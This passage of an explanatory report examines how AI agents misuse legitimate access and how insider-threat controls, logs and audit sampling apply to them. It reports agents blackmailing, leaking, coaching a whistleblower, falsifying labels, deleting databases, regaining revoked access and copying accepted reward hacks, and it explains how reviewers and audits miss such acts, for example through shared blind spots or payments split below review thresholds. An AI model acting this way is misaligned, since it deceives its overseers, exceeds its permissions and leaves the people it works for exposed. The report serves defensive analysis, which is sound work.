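Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance and distinguish it from agentic misalignment, because the agent did what Marcus, an insider, wanted. But in some runs the agent acted against him. GPT-5.5 worked out what was going on, sent facts from his files to the lawyer, and warned investors from his laptop after he told it to stop.

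Many people would sympathize with that, and the investors would be grateful. It is still misalignment, because the agent was working for Marcus, not the investors. The agent could also have been wrong about the fee, and an accusation can't be taken back once it is sent. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help and do nothing more.

#### False labels

AI developers use models as judges to label transcripts, and the labels help determine what later models learn. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as an order to maintain a surveillance system, on ethical grounds. The judges had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct label was "non-compliant" each time.

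The researchers then changed one sentence in the judge's prompt. In the standard version, transcripts with that label would serve as negative examples, which would train the refusal out of future models. In the reversed version, transcripts with the opposite label would serve that purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls under the standard version and 3.3% under the reversed one:

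*effect of the stated use* = 74.4% − 3.3% = 71.1 percentage points

The transcripts and the correct answer were the same both times, so the stated use of the label must have caused the difference. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6% and 16.7%. Judges from other developers gave the wrong label in at most 14.4% of calls under the standard version. This doesn't show that they are more reliable, because the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

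Clearer instructions helped a great deal. With a stricter definition of non-compliance, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 6.7% of calls and often declined to give a label. When the researchers instead kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline, Claude judges usually declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls.

#### A coached whistleblower

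In the last scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 plays Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading claim about how well a new model resists misuse. It raises the matter with the responsible employee, the team lead and then the company's leadership, who tell it to drop the issue.

After the launch, the employee resigns and the evidence disappears from the shared drive. Atlas tries to email outside auditors, but the mail system blocks the messages. Atlas can read a channel shared with other companies but cannot post there, so it turns to Jenny, a junior researcher who can. It gives her a link to the departed employee's files, keeps her informed of outside developments, and helps her word a post that will pass for an innocent question about methods. Jenny had approached Atlas several times herself, and Atlas warns her about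 the risk to her job, so this is not simple manipulation.

Direct leaks were rare. Models sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs, including 3 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7. How often coaching happened is unknown. Each message in the sequence can be reasonable on its own, so the researchers had no reliable way to count coaching automatically.

### What an access audit would have recorded

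None of these simulations included an IAM audit, but the permissions in each scenario show roughly what one would have found.

| Act | What the access records would show | Would tighter permissions have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing an executive | A valid account sent an internal email | Only if a person had to approve the agent's messages |
| Leaking blueprints | A valid account sent files to an outside address | Yes, by blocking outside recipients |
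| Swapping the training file | A valid account wrote to a folder it could write to | Yes, by protecting the folder, though the agent could also edit the training code |
| Altering company records | An account on Marcus's laptop edited a spreadsheet | Yes, by making financial records read-only |
| Giving a false label | A valid account submitted an allowed label | No |
| Coaching a colleague | A valid account sent internal messages, after the mail system refused an outside one | The link to the files, yes; the persuasion, no |

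In every row the account was valid and the system allowed the harmful act. An assessor checking accounts and approvals would probably have passed most of these cases. In the sabotage case, an assessor who compared privileges with roles might reasonably have asked who had approved the agent as technical lead, because it had taken on that role "through competence, not formal appointment".

The right-hand column is fairly encouraging for least privilege, since narrower permissions would have blocked the leak, the edited records and the particular file swap. Anthropic recommended comparing what an agent can read with what the people it deals with need to know, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

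Labeling is different because the job cannot be done with less access. The judge can only submit one of two labels, and it needs to be able to submit either. Access controls could block a wrong label only if the company already had the right one, and then the company would not need a judge.

The whistleblowing case shows a different limit. The mail system worked as intended, but the information still got out through an employee whose own access was authorized. Similarly, in the sabotage case, the project lead removed the agent's permission to argue in the decisions channel but left it able to change the run. The researchers did not test whether the agent would have behaved better with the channel open.

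### Damage in real workplaces

#### Replit

The best-documented early case is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was posting about the project as he went. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Gil at Gizmodo reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives.

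Lemkin had given the agent this access. He had been building the app on Replit with the agent's help for nine days, and the database was also Replit's, according to an interview with the company's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post. But the freeze existed only as an instruction. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later wrote that it had run commands "without permission". It meant without Lemkin's approval, since the database had accepted the commands.

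The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. The case looks like an error, made worse because the agent ignored an instruction. Some reports called its false statements a cover-up. One of those statements was that Lemkin could not undo the deletion, although The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit recovered the data.

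Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones. This ordinary permission boundary would have prevented the loss even if the agent's judgment had been no better.

#### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

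PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent ran into a credential problem, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletion of live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* instead reports that PocketOS let the agent operate with access to live systems. If Crane is right, the company left the token where the agent could find it but did not mean the agent to use it.

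In this case, the agent pursued an assigned aim by harmful means and was also mistaken about what the deletion would affect. Credentials were part of the problem too, as with the agents that picked up other people's exposed keys. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion.

#### Agents at Anthropic, and an angry blog post

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unwanted behavior by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect and were much less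 severe than its cybersecurity incidents.

These examples also look like harmful means, but they differ in how far the access was intended. Claude was supposed to have the fetching tool, but not to evade its limits. Anyone may be able to submit a public web form, so an access system might allow that request. The server commands and the protected data went beyond what the websites' owners allowed.

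The real case closest to the blackmail experiments involved MJ Rathbun, an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code that the agent had submitted. Lynch and colleagues recount that the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was an unusual way to pursue the ordinary goal of getting code accepted. The software allowed the agent to publish posts, and a rule about who may publish could have blocked this post while allowing harmless ones only by checking their content.

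### Are the experiments too contrived?

The 2025 blackmail experiments were contrived. The researchers implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could step in, so blackmail seemed the only way for Alex, the AI in the story, to reach its goal. They also placed an executive's affair and the plan to replace Alex close together in a short set of emails, and Anthropic concedes that a model may be inclined to use whatever it finds there. Kutasov and colleagues now think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

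That explanation makes the high rates a poor forecast for ordinary offices. It is less reassuring for unusual offices, because real companies have affairs, layoffs and executives who can't be reached, and an agent that reads everyone's mail will sometimes come across all three.

Part of the objection does not apply to the 2026 experiments, because the models had acceptable alternatives. Gemini could have refused to run the experiment. The labeling judges had an explicit option to decline and sometimes gave a false label anyway. So models sometimes misuse their access even when researchers leave them an acceptable alternative. The labeling experiment is also the hardest to dismiss as artificial, because its task is short, dull and similar to work that developers already give to models. Its weakness is that the transcripts were about AI welfare and mass surveillance, and a judge sorting customer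 complaints may have no stake in the answer.

#### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or misbehave because it thinks the scenario isn't real, so the measured rates could be too low or too high. Lynch and colleagues cite evidence for the first possibility. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. Some of its good behavior therefore depended on recognizing the test, though 7% is far below Claude Opus 4's rate of 96%.

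The sabotage results raise the opposite worry, that a model may hide its interference more often when it suspects a test. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often hid its interference and most often wrote that it might be in a test, which it did in 12 of its 20 runs. But it hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so excluding the runs in which it does mention one doesn't settle whether suspicion affected the results.

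#### Error or misalignment

Most of the workplace damage described here came from error or reckless problem-solving. There was no sign that data loss was a goal in itself for either Replit's agent or the one at PocketOS. Someone worried mainly about AI systems with hidden aims could fairly call these cases a separate problem.

Anthropic's August 2026 report on risks from its models excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this misses harm an agent does incidentally while pursuing something else, which is how he reads most of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer. An access system can't distinguish a mistaken deletion from a malicious one, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. A boundary around the live database protects against both, but an agent with an aim might search for a way around it, which a merely mistaken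 agent won't do.

The objection therefore supports ordinary access controls. If most of the damage agents do comes from error, the kind of permissions Replit and PocketOS lacked will prevent much of it.

### How often it happens

The experiments show that models from several developers can misuse valid access on purpose, and in some cases hide the misuse. They do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the situations.

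According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company monitored actual use and found attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is one stretch of output from the model, and an agent produces many of them in a single task.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent needs ten completions for each of its 2,000 monthly payments, and misbehaves exactly at those ceilings:

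*circumventions* = 20,000 × 0.01% = 2 a month

*dishonest completions* = 20,000 × 0.0002% = 0.04 a month, or about one every two years

The true rates could be far lower, and another model doing another job could have quite different rates. The counts also include only the incidents that monitoring detects. As thezvi points out, Anthropic did not notice three break-ins during its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. In the simulated sabotage, the team learned that its training run had done nothing only because the project lead asked exactly the right question. A company whose manager never asked would not record an incident.

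## Separation of duties and other controls built for insiders

A company that relies on one manager to ask the right question is poorly protected against both its employees and its AI agents. Accountants dealt with this problem long before computers by splitting sensitive jobs among several people, and security standards later adopted the method. Compliance controls therefore address insiders as well as outsiders. But the controls meant for insiders rely on assumptions about people, some of which fail for AI agents.

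### Rules written for trusted staff

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' method into computer security in 1987. They argued that military security rules were mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses mainly needed to prevent fraud and error in their records. They recommended that staff change important records only through approved programs, and that no employee control every step of a transaction. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

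In Clark and Wilson's example, a company that buys goods authorizes the order, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorizes the payment. An employee who controls all four steps can pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never arrive. If a different employee handles each step, the same fraud requires employees to conspire.

Financial-reporting law also encourages companies to adopt controls on insiders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and requires auditors of the larger companies to report on those controls. Managers and auditors usually test separation of duties as part of this work.

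NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, the catalog that US federal agencies use, explicitly addresses insiders. Control AC-5 requires organizations to separate duties because of "the potential for abuse of authorized privileges". For example, the staff who administer access do not also administer the audit functions. AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain actions, and AC-2(13) requires organizations to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk.

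Each of the main insider controls depends on something about human beings.

| Control | Example in the standards | What it assumes about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | AC-5; SOC 2 CC6.3; ISO 27001 5.3 | Accomplices are hard to find |
| Dual approval | AC-3(2) | The second approver judges independently |
| Disciplinary process | ISO 27001 6.4 | The person fears losing a job, money or liberty |
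| Background checks | ISO 27001 6.1 | Past conduct predicts future conduct |
| Compulsory leave | Usually company policy | A fraud needs its author's regular attention |
| Prompt removal of access | SOC 2 CC6.2; AC-2(13) | The danger leaves with the person |

### What insiders did with their access

Studies of real insiders show why these controls exist. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney et al., 2004) examined 23 incidents at US banks and other financial firms for the Secret Service and CERT, a security research center at Carnegie Mellon University. The insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the incidents and were authorized users with active accounts in 78%. For example, two credit union employees who had permission to update credit reports took money to improve people's credit histories, causing more than $215,000 in fraud losses.

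A later CERT study, *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), found much the same in an analysis of 80 fraud cases, 67 of them by insiders. In 52 of the 80, the culprit used access the organization had authorized, either at the time or earlier. One accountant with sole responsibility for a client's accounts added a fake employee to the payroll and paid herself through it for six years. A second person checking new employees might well have prevented this.

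Both samples leave out cases that companies never discovered or didn't disclose, so they don't measure how common insider crime is. But they show that misuse of valid access was a familiar problem long before AI models misused their access in simulated companies.

Insider cases appear to be rising. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports 21 cases of insider wrongdoing in the first half of 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. The center, a US nonprofit that tracks data breaches, attributes the increase to layoffs at technology companies and recruitment by foreign governments.

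These counts are unreliable because only 24% of the breach notices in early 2026 explained how the attack happened. The center probably missed some insider cases in 2025, since it counted only three among 3,321 breaches. The center's explanation for the increase concerns people, so the increase is not evidence about agents.

### How hard it is to find an accomplice

Separation of duties carries over well to agents when software enforces it. The accounts-payable agent can make payments but can't create orders or edit supplier records, and that restriction holds whatever the agent's aims are. Each approval also has to come through the approver's own login. Otherwise an agent can enter its supervisor's name, as Gemini did in one simulation.

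Collusion is the weak point, and studies disagree about how rare it is among people. Cummings and colleagues found accomplices in only 13 of their 67 insider cases, and most of those accomplices were outsiders. Only four cases involved a second insider. (In 14 cases, the researchers could not tell whether there was an accomplice.)

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that ACFE members reported investigating around the world. Of these, 49% involved at least two people. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together.

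Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers found their cases. The CERT cases were American and nearly all ended in convictions, while ACFE found that collusion was least common in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Separation of duties may itself raise ACFE's figure, because if it stops people from stealing alone, a larger share of the remaining frauds will involve accomplices. Even so, about half of the known frauds involved accomplices, so accomplices can't be very hard to find.

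An AI agent may find accomplices more easily than an employee would. An employee who proposes a fraud to a colleague risks being reported. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy is willing to misuse its access in some situation, the others probably are too, and they may act alike without communicating. When OpenAI's agents did exchange messages, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

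Suppose a company assigns orders, delivery records and payments to three agents that all run on the same model. Each agent has its own account and permissions, so an auditor who compares accounts with duties will find that the company has separated the duties properly. But if the model is misaligned, all three agents might cooperate in a fraud that would have required three dishonest employees.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

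Dual approval has a similar weakness. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad payments. How many get past both depends on whether the reviewers miss the same ones:

*chance that both miss* = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each reviewer's miss rate, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same payments.

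| Correlation between misses | Bad payments that pass both reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If 20 of the agent's 2,000 monthly payments are bad and two reviewers each miss 10% of bad payments, about one gets past both every five months, provided their errors are independent. If the reviewers have identical blind spots, two get through every month, the same number as with one reviewer.

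Even a 10% miss rate may be too optimistic if the paying agent is misaligned. That rate is an average over a particular mix of bad payments, and an agent that can predict what the reviewers overlook can choose bad payments they would miss. A reviewer running on the same model as the agent may be especially easy for it to predict.

Evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model share blind spots. In the labeling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, the Claude judges seemed to have a stake in the answer, so a second Claude judge would have been a poor check on the first.

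A November 2026 study had a more encouraging result: an AI reviewer checked code for cheating by agents running on the same model, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The reviewer had no evident stake in letting the cheats through, which may explain the difference. Each piece of work had only one reviewer, so the study didn't measure whether two copies of the model would miss the same cheats.

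A company can make its reviewers more independent by using models from different developers, although models trained on similar text may still share some errors. A person or a fixed rule is likely to share fewer of them. The purchase order check is useful here because it compares numbers in company records, so the agent's explanations don't affect the result. The check can miss problems, such as disputed bills that nobody has marked, but these are largely unrelated to the problems a model would miss.

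### How one accepted cheat affects other agents

The reviewer experiment was part of a larger study of whether agents influence each other's willingness to break rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

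Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The label mattered a great deal, since even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated after Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

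The AI reviewer caught nearly all of the cheats, but rejecting them did not remove them from the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code cheated too. The faulty test probably contributed, because the rejected code still showed agents how to pass it.

Separate accounts do not make agents independent if they can see each other's work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

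A company can reduce this influence by controlling when review results become visible. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. It therefore makes sense to finish reviewing work before other agents see it marked as approved. Hiding the first approver's verdict from the second also seems wise, though this is an extrapolation, because Vaid's agents were doing the work and not approving it.

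The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems that an agent could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An accounts-payable agent can usually do its job honestly, so the 94% figure does not predict what would happen with payments.

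### Human approvers who run out of time

A human approver is less likely than another model to share a model's blind spots, but has far less time. An approver who can spare one eight-hour day a month for 2,000 payments has about 14 seconds for each. That is enough to glance at the supplier's name and the amount, but not to find out whether anyone has disputed the bill.

Careless approval can also look like good work. If 20 of the 2,000 payments are bad, an approver who accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Someone who checks carefully will spend most of the day confirming that nothing is wrong. The fatigue that leads people to grant agents too many permissions could easily affect payment approvers too.

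People can ignore even clear warnings. In one case that Cummings and colleagues describe, a temporary bank worker stole 12 bags of cash deposits over three months. Each of the 12 customers complained that the money was missing, but the bank didn't investigate until the last complaint.

ACFE found a median fraud loss of $84,000 at organizations where managers reviewed transactions and accounts, and $186,000 at those where they did not. This doesn't prove that the reviews caused the difference, because companies that conduct them tend to have other controls too. The figures cover only organizations that suffered a fraud, so they can't show how many frauds a review prevents, and they don't measure how often an approver signs without looking.

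Approvers do better with fewer requests. If the company sends its approver 100 payments instead of 2,000, the approver has almost five minutes for each in the same eight hours. But the agent must not influence which payments the approver sees. If the company reviews only payments above $5,000, an agent could avoid review by splitting a larger bill into smaller payments.

Random selection avoids that problem. If software picks 5% of payments at random and the approver misses 10% of the bad ones, the approver catches any given bad payment 4.5% of the time. With 20 bad payments in a month, the chance of catching at least one is:

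1 − (1 − 0.045)²⁰ ≈ 60%

This works well against an agent that misbehaves often. It offers little protection against a single bad payment, so the company should still require approval for every unusually large one. NIST cautions against dual approval where safety depends on an immediate response.

The company can also test its approvers by adding fake bad payments to the queue, with software that prevents any money from going out. If two approvers each miss 10 of 100 fakes and their errors are independent, there should be about one fake that both missed. If they both missed the same 10, the second approval adds nothing. Many companies could run this test cheaply, and they would learn more about dual approval from it than from a record showing two names on every payment.

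### Punishment, screening, leave and dismissal

The other insider controls depend more on human psychology and circumstances. According to a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, security programs are designed for people who work fairly predictable hours and can explain their actions. Fraud examiners also look for warning signs in a person's life. ACFE reports that 39% of fraudsters lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. An agent has no household or salary, so these signs will not appear.

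#### Fear of punishment

Employers can dismiss a dishonest employee, and courts can send one to prison. In ACFE's cases, 68% of perpetrators lost their jobs. Organizations referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, or about 39% of all cases. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, told ASIS, an association of security professionals, that some fraudsters don't consider losing a job a serious consequence. Everyone in these statistics committed fraud despite the possible penalties, and the statistics don't count people who were deterred by fear of punishment.

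An agent can't go to prison, and it is unclear whether any threat would deter it. Vaid came close to testing this by adding a line to the shared record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate had received a penalty. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated. Because the line included both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment can't show which one made the difference.

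Threats can also backfire. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, the prospect of replacement made some models behave much worse. Developers can penalize bad behavior during training, which changes the model itself, but Vaid cites earlier research in which penalized models learned to hide their cheating.

#### Background checks

Background checks often fail to flag people who later commit fraud. According to ACFE, 64% of defrauded organizations had run a check on the perpetrator before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. These figures leave out anyone an employer rejected because of a check, so they understate the value of checks.

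A company can learn more about an agent before giving it a job than an employer can learn about an applicant. It can test the same model thousands of times, and the results apply to every copy that runs with the same instructions and tools. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and most of Vaid's agents followed the rules until they saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted. A company that plans to have agents work together with access to each other's work should therefore test them that way.

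#### Compulsory leave

Many frauds need regular upkeep, so compulsory leave and job rotation can expose them. An employee who hides a theft by altering statements has to keep altering them, and a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice the discrepancy. ACFE found that the median loss was 49% lower at organizations with either control ($65,000) than at those with neither ($128,000), though other controls at the same organizations may account for some of the difference.

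A company can apply the idea behind mandatory leave to an agent by temporarily replacing it. Vaid's results suggest that handing the work to a fresh agent helps. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

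Starting a new conversation may therefore remove a habit that the agent picked up at work, but not tendencies from training, which the new copy has too. To expose those, the company should have a different model or a person do the job for two weeks and compare the payments with the agent's. If early payments to Acme stop in that time, the company should find out why.

#### Prompt removal of access

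Departing employees can do harm if their accounts stay open, and sometimes even if the accounts are closed. Randazzo and colleagues describe an employee of a financial company who planted malicious code before quitting over a bonus. The code deleted 10 billion files, and the damage cost about $3 million to repair. Cummings and colleagues report that a recently dismissed employee persuaded someone to reactivate a remote access account.

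A company can disable an agent's account in seconds, but the agent may still have other ways in. OpenAI's agents regained internet access after OpenAI revoked their credentials, so a company also has to look for other accounts and stored keys. Dismissing a dishonest employee removes that person's motives from the company. But if the accounts-payable agent turns out to favor Acme, closing its account may not remove that preference, because the company's purchasing agent may run on the same model and share it.

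NIST tells organizations to disable the accounts of high-risk people when there is reliable evidence that they intend to use their access to cause harm. For an agent, the equivalent would be evidence that its model tends to misuse access, which should lead the company to check every account that uses the model. To do this, the company needs to know which model runs under each account, as well as who owns the account.

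## Logs and access reviews: what an auditor would see

Before a company disables every account that runs on a suspect model, it needs evidence of what the model did. Most of that evidence comes from logs, which are computer records of who did what and when. An unwanted payment by the accounts-payable agent would leave a clear entry in the log, but the company could still pass its audit without anyone noticing that the payment was unwanted.

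### From a payment to an audit opinion

Suppose the agent pays the disputed $9,400 bill. The payment system logs the time, account, supplier, amount and result ("allowed"). The entry goes to a central store, where software alerts security staff to suspicious patterns, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. This payment fits no such pattern, so probably nobody reads the entry.

Some weeks later, a manager does an access review using a list of accounts and their permissions. The list shows that the agent may pay bills of up to $10,000, but it doesn't include the payment. The manager knows that the agent still does this job and confirms the permission.

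Keiter's *SOC 2 Challenges*, a guide from an accounting firm, explains that for some controls the auditor draws a sample from a list of every event that should have triggered the control. For access controls, those events are mostly changes in access, such as new accounts, new permissions and departures. The agent's account may therefore appear on the list only in the year the company created it, as long as its permissions stay the same.

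The auditor also has to be satisfied that the list is complete. Some companies can't produce a log of access changes, so they save a report of everyone's access each week and work out the changes by comparing the reports. An account that an agent created on Monday and deleted on Thursday could be missing from every report.

If the samples show that staff approved access properly and reviewed it on time, the auditor can conclude that the access controls worked. That conclusion may be correct, but the auditor may have reached it without examining any payments.

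### Whose name is on the entry

A log entry identifies an account, but more than one person or program may use that account. Employees often give an agent their own password or token to do a task. The OpenID Foundation (2026), in comments to NIST, compares this to giving another person your password. The agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every log, and an investigator can't tell which of them made a payment. A manager may get the blame for something the agent did, or may commit fraud and blame the agent.

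Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If the accounts-payable agent, the purchasing agent and two clerks all use one account, any of the four could have made a log entry under its name. The machine's address may narrow this down, but it can't distinguish between the two agents if they run on the same server.

Both practices are common. In a March 2026 survey, 43% of organizations ran agents under shared or generic accounts and 31% let them work under a person's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Only 36% gave agents their own identity. The answers overlap because many organizations do more than one of these. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations in the same survey could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

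Another survey, cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), found that only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities. The gap between 36% and 21.9% suggests that the numbers depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Software vendors, which benefit if companies worry about this, were also involved in both surveys. But neither survey suggests that most companies could reliably trace a payment to the agent that made it.

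When an agent acts for a person, its token can identify the agent and the person in separate fields, so the log shows that the agent made a payment on a manager's behalf. Otsuka and colleagues find that this works for one step of delegation. If the agent hands the job to a second agent, which hands it to a third, no standard ready for general use lets the payment system trace the request back to the person who started it.

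The Cloud Security Alliance recommends tying every meaningful action to the agent, the person or system that started it, the authorization in force at the time, and the environment the agent ran in. Recording the model's version and instructions would also be sensible, because the model behind an account can change.

Attribution is even harder between companies. Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16 without knowing which model had attacked it. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

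Giving the accounts-payable agent its own identity would let the company rule out the manager and the clerks as the source of the payment, but not determine why the agent made it.

### Quarterly reviews and a weekend of events

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July intrusion, most of which took place over a weekend. An access review held on one day each quarter has about a 3% chance of falling within any particular three-day period. Even if it did, the manager would be reading a list of permissions rather than a list of events.

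Reviews are better at catching things that stay behind. Even without the outage that led investigators to them, a quarterly review should eventually have exposed the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in its package store. But an improper account or permission that appears at a random time will last, on average, for half the interval between reviews:

*average wait* = 90 days ÷ 2 = 45 days

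The accounts-payable agent makes about 3,000 payments in 45 days.

An agent can also change while its permissions stay the same. Security Today's *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance* argues that quarterly or annual reviews suit the pace at which people's jobs change, but a new model or tool can expand what an agent can do without changing its access profile. If the company moves the agent to a new model in February, the manager who reviews its access in March will see the same list of permissions as in December. A company could deal with this fairly easily by holding a review whenever the model changes.

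Someone also has to read the logs between reviews. At ten seconds per event, one person would need about 47 hours to read 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents instead and finished in hours, though it says the work would usually take days. AI had also helped it detect the intrusion by connecting separate warning signals.

The company first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Other companies would benefit from choosing a model they can run themselves before they need one.

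Fast detection helps little if nobody acts on it. OpenAI received an alert on June 27, Axios reported, but its agents carried on. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

### Twelve bad payments among 6,000

Some auditors do test payments, for example when they examine a company's financial controls. They rarely have time to look at all of them, so they take a sample. The accounts-payable agent makes 6,000 payments in a quarter. Suppose that 12 of them are bad, which is 0.2%, and that the auditor picks *n* payments at random. The sample misses every bad payment only if all *n* come from the 5,988 good ones, so the chance of including at least one bad payment is:

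1 − (5,988/6,000 × 5,987/5,999 × … for *n* terms) ≈ 1 − 0.998ⁿ

| Payments in the sample | Chance of including at least one bad payment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 25 | 5% |
| 60 | 11% |
| 1,325 | 95% |

Real samples are at the small end of this table. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023), a study of seven large firms by Britain's audit regulator, found that the firms test 10 to 60 items for a control that operates many times a day, and one to three for a quarterly control. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015), six large firms described policies that work out to samples of 22 to 59 items. Both studies are about financial audits, but Linford & Co, an audit firm, says the tables it uses for SOC 2 follow the AICPA's sampling guide, which most of the firms in the British study also rely on.

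Auditing a longer period doesn't help unless auditors also enlarge the sample more than they normally do. Over a full year the agent would make 24,000 payments, 48 of them bad, and a sample of 60 would still have only an 11% chance of including at least one bad payment.

Auditors choose these sample sizes to find out whether a control fails often, and the sizes work well for that purpose. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5%. If the control failed that often, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But the company described here has only 12 bad payments out of 6,000, far fewer than the 300 that a 5% failure rate would produce.

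Suppose the disputed bill happens to be in the auditor's sample. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor tests whether the company applied its controls as prescribed. The auditor sees that the agent made the payment under its own user account, that a manager had approved its role, that $9,400 is under the limit, and that the amount and bank details match an open order, so there is no deviation to report.

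Finding a bad payment therefore takes two steps:

*chance of a finding* = *chance that the sample includes a bad payment* × *chance that the auditor recognizes it*

An auditor who checks only whether the agent had permission will find nothing wrong with any payment within its permissions, even after examining all 6,000. The PCAOB standard warns more generally that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss an error if the procedure doesn't suit the purpose.

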